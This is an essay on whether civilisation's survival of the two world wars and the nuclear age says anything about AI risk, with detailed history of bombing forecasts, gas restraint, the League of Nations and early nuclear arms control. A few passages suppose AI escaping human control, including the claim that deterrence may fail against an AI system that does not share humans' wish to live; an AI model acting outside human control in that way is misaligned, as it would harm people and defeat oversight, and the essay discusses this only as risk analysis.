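# What surviving the world wars and nuclear weapons tells us about AI risk

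## The argument from survival and the history behind it

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence, through misuse or because people lose control of it, does harm on the scale of whole societies or the whole species. People who argue about how likely that is often appeal to the twentieth century. Earlier generations fought two world wars and then built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and civilisation is still here. The argument from survival is the inference that because civilisation survived those earlier grave threats, it will probably survive the next one. In steps:

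1. Informed people thought earlier threats, above all total war and nuclear weapons, likely to end civilisation.
2. Civilisation survived.
3. So either the threats were smaller than people feared, or societies cope with threats of this kind.
4. AI is relevantly similar to those threats.
5. So an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

An opposite argument, from luck, starts with the same record:

1. Civilisation survived the nuclear age.
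2. It did so partly by luck. At several moments a different officer on duty, or one different order, could have started a nuclear war.
3. Luck with one danger gives no protection against the next.
4. So the record gives no reason to expect that civilisation will survive AI.

The argument from survival has the stronger conclusion, that an AI catastrophe is improbable. The argument from luck, even if it works, only removes a reason for comfort, so someone who accepts it still needs separate grounds for thinking AI dangerous.

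### Both arguments in 2026

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. President Trump called such fears a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, then told reporters that Trump meant "we've all seen this movie before", with the media getting excited and everybody expecting to be dead in ten years. Truthout reported the remarks in *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

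Other writers argue that the world has avoided nuclear war by luck. According to a Russian-language essay on the Azerbaijani news site Minval, Washington and Moscow were one or two decisions away from nuclear war in October 1962, and the world has often come very close to one during its 81 years without it. The columnist Walter Rubel, in KRWG's *Heed the cries for help coming from AI researchers* (2026), recalls Stanislav Petrov, who was running a Soviet early-warning centre in 1983 when it reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov suspected a false alarm and waited. Rubel stresses that a human was there to wait, and that with AI there may not be one.

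Johnson gave no examples, but the political scientist John Mueller gives many in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). After the First World War, many people, including a British prime minister, expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, the novelist H.G. Wells thought the end of all life was close, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected an even bigger war. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, then among the best-known scholars of international relations, said that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war" and that nothing could prevent it.

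This evidence strongly supports step 1, that informed people feared the worst, but it is less reliable as a list of false alarms. The prime minister was wrong about the end of European civilisation but right about nearly everything else. The war he dreaded came in 1939 and was worse than the one before.

A failed forecast also proves more when the forecaster was more confident. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views of a danger: that it has a 90 percent chance of striking within ten years, or that it has no chance at all. If ten years pass without it striking, their belief in the alarming view should fall from 50 percent to about 9. If the alarming view had put the chance at 10 percent, their belief should fall only to about 47. Morgenthau, who saw no way out, does badly on this test, though he was careful not to name a date. Mueller complains that today's AI alarmists, at 10 percent,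 will be free in a decade to claim that they were "90 percent right". That is true, but it is true of anyone who makes a modest forecast, including a correct one. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer who sheltered under school desks in Cold War drills and then sat through decades of climate warnings is sceptical of the new alarm but unwilling to dismiss it, which seems about right as a response to the list.

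The weakest point in the argument is step 3, which leaves out luck. A society can handle a large threat badly and still survive, and its record of survival will then look the same as that of a society that handled the threat well. So there are at least three explanations of survival (a small threat, a competent response and luck), and they can all be partly true.

The two explanations that step 3 allows lead to opposite advice. If the old threats were overblown, it makes sense to discount the new warnings, but if societies coped, they did so by taking measures, many of them slow and unpopular, and the lesson is to take such measures again. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, takes the second view in CBS News' *Rep. Ro Khanna says "international agreement" on AI is needed with China*, where he asks for international monitoring, with checks on data centres. Mueller quotes with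 approval a newspaper editorial's line that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", which is in tension with his impatience towards the people urging society to do so.

Crediting our survival to statecraft also leaves open whether that skill will carry over to new threats. A columnist on the blog Rim Country Gazette writes that "Our survival was not an accident" and praises a line of American presidents for their restraint. (The column dates the Cuban missile crisis to 1963 instead of 1962, and the NATO exercise Able Archer to 1968 instead of 1983.) But the same columnist thinks present-day politicians lack their predecessors' seriousness. On that view, societies coped because of who happened to be in charge, and different leaders may be in charge when the next threat comes.

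### From 1914 to 2026

The First World War (1914–1918) killed about 15 to 20 million people and saw the first large-scale use of poison gas. The Second World War (1939–1945) killed 60 million or more. Both were total wars, in which a state commits its whole economy and population to the war and treats the enemy's economy and population as targets. By the end of the Second World War, air forces were burning entire cities.

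In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and within a few years both countries had hydrogen bombs, the largest hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Harvard Gazette (2024) dates their rivalry, the Cold War, from 1946 to the fall of the Soviet Union in 1991. The rivalry came closest to open war in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island.

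Treaties followed. In 1963 the two powers and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, committed states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Agreements in 1972 limited missiles and missile defences, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut the long-range arsenals. Stockpiles eventually fell by about 80 percent. The New York Review of Books called this a notable achievement but noted that the agreements behind it had been lapsing since 2002, when the United States left the 1972 missile defence treaty.

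Public fear of nuclear war had largely faded by then. It returned in 2022, when Vladimir Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons during the war in Ukraine and said that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had "created a precedent" (New Statesman, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), that year's NPT review conference also ended without consensus, and the nuclear-armed states are now spending on deterrence rather than cooperation.

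Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy in 1963 thought possible within a decade. Several of the treaties no longer exist, which complicates any argument that they produced this record.

### How nuclear danger was managed

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Roughly, a state holds back when the chance of retaliation, multiplied by the damage it would do, exceeds what the state could gain by attacking. The Cold War standoff is the usual example. In 1953 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life.

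A threat to retaliate is worth little if a surprise attack could destroy the forces meant to carry it out. Each side would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis and to suspect the other of planning to do so. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first nuclear attack, removes much of that pressure. Submarines provide it best because they are hard to find. When the USS George Washington went on patrol in November 1960 with sixteen nuclear missiles aboard, the Soviet Union had no dependable way to locate it.

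All this works only on deliberate decisions. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, credit deterrence with holding off intentional threats, but the prospect of retaliation can't stop a faulty radar from raising a false alarm. The economist Thomas Schelling pictured two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither would choose to strike one, yet either might raise the risk of fire by provocation or mistake. The luck argument rests on near misses of that sort, which could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, revives the images of the scorpions and the people with matches, but argues that both stood for human beings who wanted to live, and an AI system may not share that wish. If he is right, step 4 is doubtful for at least one of the main methods that worked before.

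Deterrence did nothing to limit how many states held nuclear weapons. Proliferation is the spread of these weapons to states that did not have them, as when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Arms control means rivals agreeing to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. For example, START capped each side at 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers.

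Rivals who sign such limits then need verification, a way to check that the others comply. Disagreement over verification can prevent a treaty that both sides want. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed mainly on how many inspections to allow. Seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. They asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviets offered three. The negotiators never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground testing legal.

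### What "survival" covers

"We survived" can mean that people avoided a major war, that civilisation survived, or that humanity did. Only the last two are true of the world wars. All three have been true of the nuclear age so far, if a major war means one fought directly between the nuclear superpowers.

The two records therefore support different claims. The world wars show that industrial societies can recover from surprisingly heavy destruction after prevention has failed. West Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945 but had fast-growing economies ten years later. The nuclear record is about prevention and has no evidence on how well societies would recover from a full nuclear exchange, because there has never been one.

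Commentators move between these meanings without marking the change. Johnson was talking about whether everyone dies. Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, reads the decades since 1945 as evidence that the spread of nuclear weapons does not lead to nuclear conflict, which is a claim about avoiding war. (He accepts that reassuring record in full and still thinks AI the greater worry, so for him the argument fails at step 4.)

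The word "catastrophe" in step 5 is similarly ambiguous. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or wrecks its institutions worldwide but leaves survivors. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. The Second World War killed roughly 3 percent of the people then alive, which puts it somewhere near the lower edge of a global catastrophe and nowhere near an existential one. The twentieth century offers little reassurance about an AI catastrophe on that scale, since two world wars began within 25 years of each other. The world wars also provide little evidence about the risk of extinction, because the armies that fought them had no means of causing it. The nuclear age is the remaining evidence, but specialists still dispute whether even an all-out nuclear war would kill everyone.

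### Which evidence tests which step

Case histories of the two world wars are evidence on steps 1 and 2, since they show what informed people feared and what condition civilisation was in afterwards. The claim in step 3 that societies cope must be tested against the history of arms control and the reasons so few states built the bomb. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, credits a robust non-proliferation regime, while the Minval essay gives more weight to superpower pressure and the high cost of the programmes. Surveys, experiments and simulated crises offer some evidence on whether people refrain from using nuclear weapons out of principle or calculation. Records of crises, false alarms and accidents test the rival explanation that civilisation survived by luck.

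The other half of step 3 is the claim that the threats were smaller than people feared. Statistics on war can show whether major wars have become rarer or whether the quiet since 1945 could be due to chance. Estimates of the probability of nuclear war address the size of the danger directly, but it is hard to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

Selection effects, distortions that arise because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them, can undermine the move from step 2 to step 3. Some philosophers hold that these effects create an "anthropic shadow", which hides the past risk of events that would have left no historians. Step 4 depends on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons. This comparison is common, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from it.

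## Records of the two world wars: what was feared, what was done, what happened

After 1918 most people in Europe already believed that another great war would be a disaster. Governments had about twenty years to prevent or prepare for one. They did not prevent it, but they left detailed files on what they expected, so we can compare their fears with what happened.

### Prevention after 1918

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, was the main attempt to prevent another war. Its members promised to submit their disputes to arbitration or to the League's Council, and to wait three months after a ruling before going to war. If a member broke that promise, the others were to cut off trade and finance with it at once. The Council could recommend military action but not order it, most of its decisions required unanimity, and the United States never joined the League.

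This worked on small states when the great powers agreed. In 1925 Greek troops entered Bulgaria after a border shooting. They left when the Council told them to, and Greece paid compensation. It didn't work on great powers. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. When the League's Assembly condemned the occupation more than a year later, Japan announced that it was leaving the League and kept Manchuria. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members did impose sanctions, but they left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France still hoped for Italy's help against Germany and would not risk losing it to enforce the rules.

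The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a narrower aim and did better for a while. The United States, Britain and Japan had begun an expensive race to build battleships. The treaty fixed the battleship tonnage of the five main naval powers in a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan and 1.75 each for France and Italy. It also capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and stopped most construction for ten years. Japan accepted the lower number in return for an American and British promise not to fortify most of their Pacific islands. There were no inspectors. Each government reported its own ships, and its rivals could rely on the fact that a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. (Weight was easier to hide. Italy and Japan both built cruisers heavier than the rules allowed.)

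The limits on battleships held for about fourteen years, but navies built more cruisers because the treaty did not restrict their number. A 1927 conference failed to close that gap, and a 1930 treaty closed only part of it. In Japan, a faction of naval officers who resented the ratio gradually became dominant. Japan gave the required two years' notice in 1934, and the original treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship Yamato, with nearly twice the displacement the treaty had allowed.

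The other two agreements had no means of enforcement. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their manufacture or storage. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. The United States and Japan signed but did not ratify until the 1970s. Under the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, about sixty states, including Germany, Italy and Japan, renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact did not stop those three from starting wars, though prosecutors at Nuremberg later relied on it when they charged German leaders with waging aggressive war.

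The naval treaty restrained great powers the longest because each of them, for a time, preferred it to an arms race. None of these agreements could stop a great power that had decided it wanted a war.

### Forecasts of the bombing war

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through." British officials had already been trying to work out what bombing would do. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of Britain's wartime social services (1950), traces their estimates to the German raids of the First World War. Those raids killed 1,413 people in Britain, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015).

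Planners estimated casualties by multiplying the tons of bombs an enemy could drop by the number of people each ton would kill or injure. The Air Staff based the second number on sixteen night raids on London in 1917–18, which had caused about 52 casualties per ton. It rounded this to 50, a third of them deaths. For the whole country, the figure had been 16 casualties per ton.

The London sample was poor. Titmuss notes in *The Expected Consequences* that two raids accounted for over 40 percent of its 1,088 casualties. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush for a shelter caused another 28. Another official source gave a higher tonnage for the same raids. Using that tonnage and excluding those 158 people lowers the ratio to about 38 casualties per ton.

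The estimated tonnage of bombs kept growing. In 1922 the forecast was 75 tons a day on London. By 1937 the Air Staff expected 644 tons a day, and possibly 3,500 tons in the opening attack. Most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the multiplier of 50 came from, but they kept using it. In 1937 a committee assumed a sixty-day attack and estimated 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured.

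In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton of bombs, after reports that 42 tons had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March. By mid-1939 the Home Office had figures for almost all of the Spanish Civil War, in which 730 tons had fallen on Barcelona and caused only 17 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether everyone who needed those figures saw them.

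Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008) uses the late-1930s assumptions to calculate that an all-out attack beginning on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, would have killed or seriously wounded just over 1.1 million people by the end of the month. In fact, German bombs killed no British civilians in 1939.

The government acted on its forecasts. It had handed out about 38 million gas masks by the Munich crisis of September 1938 and about 1.5 million steel garden shelters by the outbreak of war. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. It also set aside two-thirds of London's maternity beds for air-raid casualties, as Titmuss describes in *Evacuation*.

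Officials had planned to move 4 million people, mainly mothers and children, out of the cities. About 1.5 million left in September 1939. Until six days before the war, the Treasury had barred the towns and villages that took them in from spending money on their reception. When no bombers came, many evacuees went home. About 900,000 had returned by January 1940, eight months before the heavy raids began, according to *Child evacuees in the Second World War* (2019).

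The table compares the forecasts with what happened. The death toll is the official count from *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*, and the other figures come from Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress*.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first two weeks | Under 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Killed and injured per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities, 1940–41 |
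| Deaths | 600,000 in sixty days | 60,595 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

The death toll includes about 9,000 people killed by flying bombs and rockets, which the pre-war planners had not considered.

### Error or preparation?

The gap in deaths is even larger than the table shows, because the forecast covered only two months. The worst month of the Blitz, the main German bombing campaign of September 1940 to May 1941, was September, with 6,968 deaths according to *The Blitz*. At most about 14,000 people can therefore have died in any two months of the campaign, and the forecast was more than forty times that number.

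Planners expected 17 deaths per ton of bombs, while large British cities suffered four or five, which accounts for a factor of about four in the gap between forecast and actual deaths. The remaining factor of ten or so comes from the amount of bombing and where the bombs fell. Preparation explains little of that remainder, because the estimate of 644 tons a day already included deductions for British fighters and anti-aircraft guns. Planners had also assumed that the bombers would fly from Germany, but in 1940 many flew from captured airfields in France and the Low Countries, which were much closer. The German air force fell far short of the forecast even though these airfields made its task easier.

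Preparation had more effect on deaths per ton. In London in early 1941, a ton of bombs caused about 20 casualties in the most crowded districts and 3 in the most thinly populated, so moving people even a few miles helped. Until June 1944, air raids put children in hospital at less than half the rate for women under 65. *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, an appendix to Titmuss's history, attributes the children's low rate to evacuation. The Blitz killed 5,184 children, and roughly 5,000 more might have died if children had been as exposed as women.

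The effect of shelters and rescue work is harder to measure. Even on the generous assumption that they halved the number of deaths, the Blitz would have killed about 80,000 people in nine months without them, far fewer than the 600,000 feared in two months. Titmuss gives the government's measures part of the credit but doesn't say how much. He also blames the overestimate on the uncritical use of old figures, a lack of research on explosives and an exaggerated idea of German strength. On these numbers, forecasting error explains most of the gap, and preparation probably saved thousands or tens of thousands of lives.

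This is good evidence for one half of step 3 in the argument from survival, the claim that the threat was smaller than people feared. But the planners also made mistakes in the other direction. They underestimated homelessness so badly that it took the authorities by surprise. For every civilian killed, 35 people were bombed out of their homes, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million had been homeless for at least a time. (The predicted collapse of public morale did not come either, except perhaps in Italy, according to Times Higher Education's *The Bombing War*, a review of the historian Richard Overy's book of that name.)

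Better research did not make forecasts of bomb damage reliable. In June 1940 two British scientists, J.D. Bernal and F. Garwood, forecast the effects of a raid by 500 bombers on Coventry, and a government publication later announced that the real raid had exactly confirmed their forecast. Titmuss found that only 330 bombers had taken part and that they had dropped half the bombs the scientists had assumed. If the damage matched the forecast, the scientists had underestimated the effect of each bomb by about half.

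Overestimating the danger of bombing carried its own risks. Fear of bombing was one reason Britain gave way to Hitler at Munich in 1938. Churchill later wrote that ministers "had to imagine the most frightful scenes of ruin" if they quarrelled with Hitler.

### The bombing of Germany and Japan

Britain's light losses also depended on who was bombing it. Bombing killed about 353,000 people in Germany, according to The Irish Times' *Wreaking havoc from the skies over Europe*. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*, based on captured records and interviews as the war ended, put the German dead at about 300,000 and the homeless at 7.5 million. For Europe as a whole, *The Bombers and the Bombed* (Overy, 2013) puts the dead at around 600,000, the number the British committee had forecast for Britain alone in two months.

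In Japan, bombing killed people at a rate closer to what the planners had feared. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) counted about 330,000 dead in nine months, including those killed by the atomic bombs. The first great fire raid on Tokyo, in March 1945, killed or injured about 185,000 people. Burns were the main cause of death and injury. Churchill had warned Parliament in 1934 that incendiary bombs were the most dangerous form of air attack, but five of the first eight handbooks and memoranda from Britain's Air Raid Precautions Department dealt with gas.

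Preparation did not decide which countries suffered most. Dickinson (2019), reviewing the same book by Overy, notes that Overy contrasts Germany's effective civil defence with an almost complete lack of it in Italy. Yet Germany lost about six times as many civilians as Italy, where roughly 60,000 died. The Allies dropped several times as many bombs on Germany and aimed far more of them at city centres. German shelters saved lives but could not make up for these differences in the attack.

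The interwar fear of bombing is an imperfect example of a false alarm. The forecast for London in 1939 was completely wrong, but six years later bombers did roughly the damage to Tokyo that people had feared they could do to a large city.

### Why the armies did not use gas

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and most people expected it to be used in the next war. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all had large stocks of gas during the Second World War. Germany also had tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies had. But none of the four used gas against another on the battlefield in Europe.

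Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation for why Britain and Germany did not use gas on each other in the Second World War, and there is good evidence for it. In 1942 Churchill publicly warned that if Germany used gas on the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on German cities. Hitler's experts told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. In July 1944, with flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany and told them to leave morality out of it. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate with gas.

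Gas use outside Europe supports the same conclusion. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 even though it had ratified the Geneva Protocol, and Japan used gas repeatedly in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, and most of their soldiers had no masks.

But retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because the same governments bombed each other's cities. Britain and Germany each had bombers and feared the other's, and both began the war with some restraint, which broke down within a year. One difference is that air forces believed bombing could win the war, while few generals believed gas could. Gas contaminates ground that an attacker has to cross, its effect depends on the wind, and it does far less against people with masks. In *ARP*, a book on air-raid precautions, the biologist Haldane (1938) wrote that a good mask would protect its wearer in air where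 a single breath would probably kill an unprotected man.

Britain's preparations for a gas attack may have helped to prevent one, though nobody has found a way to show that they did. Its millions of gas masks reduced what Germany could gain from using gas, and a modest threat is enough to deter an attacker who has little to gain.

The legal norm is the hardest part to weigh. It did not restrain Italy or Japan, and in 1940 Britain planned to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if the Germans landed. But President Roosevelt called gas inhumane and promised the United States would never use it first. The United States kept that promise against Japan in 1945, even though Japan had almost no means of striking back at American territory. Years of public disgust before the war had also left most armies reluctant to train for gas or plan around it. The norm probably mattered most in this indirect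 way. It counted for much less when a government thought its survival was at stake, as Britain's did in 1940.

All of this applies only to armies fighting enemies who could retaliate. Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers and gas vans. The victims could not retaliate, and the Geneva Protocol did not protect them because it covered only the use of gas in war between states.

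### The settlement after 1945

The victors of 1945 could learn from the failures of 1919. The United Nations Charter let the Security Council order sanctions or military action, whereas the League of Nations' Council could only recommend force. It also gave the five strongest victors permanent seats and a veto. This was unfair to other countries, but it kept the great powers in the organization. None of them has left, whereas Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League. The American government put leading Republicans on its negotiating team, and the Senate, which had refused to approve the League, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

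The contrast between the two postwar periods was even sharper over money. In 1921 the Allies demanded 132 billion gold marks from Germany, while the United States pressed its allies to repay their war loans. Under the Marshall Plan of 1948, the United States gave Western Europe, including West Germany and Italy, about $13 billion, mostly as grants. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, said the aim was to make war between France and Germany "materially impossible", since neither could secretly build up the industries it would need for one. This arrangement later grew into the European Union.

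The designers of the postwar order often said they were correcting the mistakes of 1919, and many of their changes did address a particular failure. But their early plans for Germany did not apply that lesson. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill briefly endorsed a plan to strip Germany of its heavy industry, and the first American occupation orders forbade steps to revive the German economy. American policy changed in 1947, when much of Europe was short of food and coal and officials in Washington feared that communist parties would benefit. The Soviet Union took heavy reparations from eastern Germany.

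Fear of the Soviet Union pushed the United States in the same direction as the memory of Versailles. Allied troops also occupied all of Germany and stayed there, whereas after 1918 they had occupied only part of it, for about a decade. The results in Western Europe were far better than those of the 1920s, but it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the lessons of Versailles.

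## Negotiated control of nuclear weapons, from the Baruch Plan to New START

The United Nations Charter does not mention nuclear weapons. Delegates signed it in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, and hardly any of them knew the test was coming. A few physicists had already spent years worrying about how to control such a weapon. Their efforts failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty restraining their nuclear programmes for another eighteen years.

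### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled to England from the Nazis, saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. If a neutron hitting an atom knocked two neutrons loose, each of those could hit another atom, and the reaction would multiply. The historian Weart writes that for more than five years only Szilard concentrated on the problem.

Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the researcher Katja Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, what Szilard had hoped to gain, since a patent normally makes an invention public. Her study of Szilard does not settle the question. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary by the AI-risk institute that published the study, says he may have wanted either to hide the idea or to interest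 the military in it, neither of which the patent achieved.

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Szilard wanted the two physicists most likely to think of a chain reaction, Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, to keep quiet about it, but a bad cold delayed him. Ord (2022) finds in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week.

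Fermi thought caution meant playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Fermi eventually agreed to hold back some results. Joliot-Curie refused, and in April 1939 his team published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Grace concludes that the French publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. But if three people could have the idea in a week, withholding the measurements would probably have delayed those programmes by months rather than years.

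Szilard had more success in America. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. In 1940 he persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on the element now known as plutonium. The Germans rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, whose supply the Allies could sabotage. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced that choice, but he adds that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently didn't notice. According to *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), the Americans also nearly ruled out graphite. Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

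Szilard also helped start the American project. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt set up a committee, which achieved little. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the war as in the previous three. Ord credits the increase largely to a British report and to Mark Oliphant, a physicist who flew over to ask why the Americans were ignoring it. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

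### What secrecy achieved and what it cost

Once governments took over, they made secrecy compulsory, but it still failed against the Soviet Union. Soviet spies collected about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb, by one Soviet estimate. Ord cites estimates that this saved the Soviet project one to two years. He also points out that the most valuable secret was that a bomb could be built, which the bombing of Hiroshima revealed. He thinks a rival would learn key ideas within two months to two years even with security like that at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

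Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, are more worried about what secrecy did to the American government. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, controlled who knew what. He told President Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. But the Soviet economy was about fourteen times the size of the Manhattan Project's total cost, so the country could afford a bomb if it wanted one badly enough. The scientific administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant disagreed with Groves, as did Szilard, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case. Military planners were also uninformed about the stockpile. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven.

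These three accounts of secrecy differ partly because they describe different things. Grace studied a few scientists withholding individual results, Ord looked at a state trying to keep out spies, and Zaidi and Dafoe looked at officials making policy with bad information. But Ord directly disagrees with Zaidi and Dafoe about the Smyth Report, the official account of the bomb project that the US government published in August 1945. Ord thinks it was of little use to the Soviets because they already knew most of it. Zaidi and Dafoe call it especially helpful and note that the Soviet secret police had a translation printed in 30,000 copies. Both could be right, since a public book can go to thousands of engineers who would never be allowed to see a spy's report.

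Secrecy therefore bought some time, at a price. Governments did little with that time to arrange control of the bomb.

### Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr opposed secrecy in science on principle. In 1944 he proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready and opening talks on joint control. He met Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August. In his memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of an arms race and asked for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. He did not explain how anyone would inspect factories, handle uranium or dispose of existing bombs.

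Ord writes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt of the idea, but Churchill then blocked it. Zaidi and Dafoe say Bohr only thought he had persuaded Roosevelt, who mainly wondered afterwards whether Bohr was a security risk. The record better supports their account. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note that rejected telling the world about the bomb and called for enquiries into whether Bohr was leaking information to the Russians.

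Ord argues that Bohr's plan had little downside because Soviet spies were already supplying the technical secrets. He seems right about the information, but the plan's potential benefits are much harder to judge because nobody made Stalin the offer while he was still an ally.

### International ownership

After Hiroshima, ideas like Bohr's became official policy for a few months. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The State Department then asked a committee to work out an American proposal. Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, led the committee. A group of consultants led by Oppenheimer wrote most of the proposal, which the committee finished in March 1946 as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

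The consultants started from the belief that inspection alone would not work. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, so if governments could own reactors, inspectors would have to judge what each government intended to do with them. The plan avoided this problem by taking dangerous activities out of national hands altogether:

- An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines onwards.
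- Only the Authority could run plants capable of making bomb material, and it would also do research on weapons.
- Governments and companies could run safer plants under licence, using material that the Authority had "denatured" so that it would not work in a bomb. (This was a technical mistake. No such treatment exists.)
- The Authority would spread its plants among many countries.

Under these rules a national uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, so anyone who found one would have proof of a violation. The report proposed spreading the plants among countries in case the system collapsed. If one country seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and the others could seize the plants on theirs. Los Alamos National Laboratory compares the report's reliance on cooperation rather than punishment to the Geneva Protocol, but the protocol lacked the report's main idea,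 a way to warn everyone that a country was preparing to break the agreement.

The United States would hand over its information, its plants and finally its bombs in stages. The report set no date for the Americans to stop making bombs.

### What Baruch changed, and why the Soviet Union refused

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He presented the plan with several changes. Countries that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Private companies could keep mining and refining uranium. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources.

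OSTI's *international control*, part of a US government history of the bomb project, describes enforcement as Baruch's one major change to the report. The report had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that it had also avoided the veto question.

Baruch's stand on the veto made little practical sense. The only real sanction against a great power was war, as Acheson and others pointed out, and other countries could go to war without a vote. The survey was a more serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to proceed.

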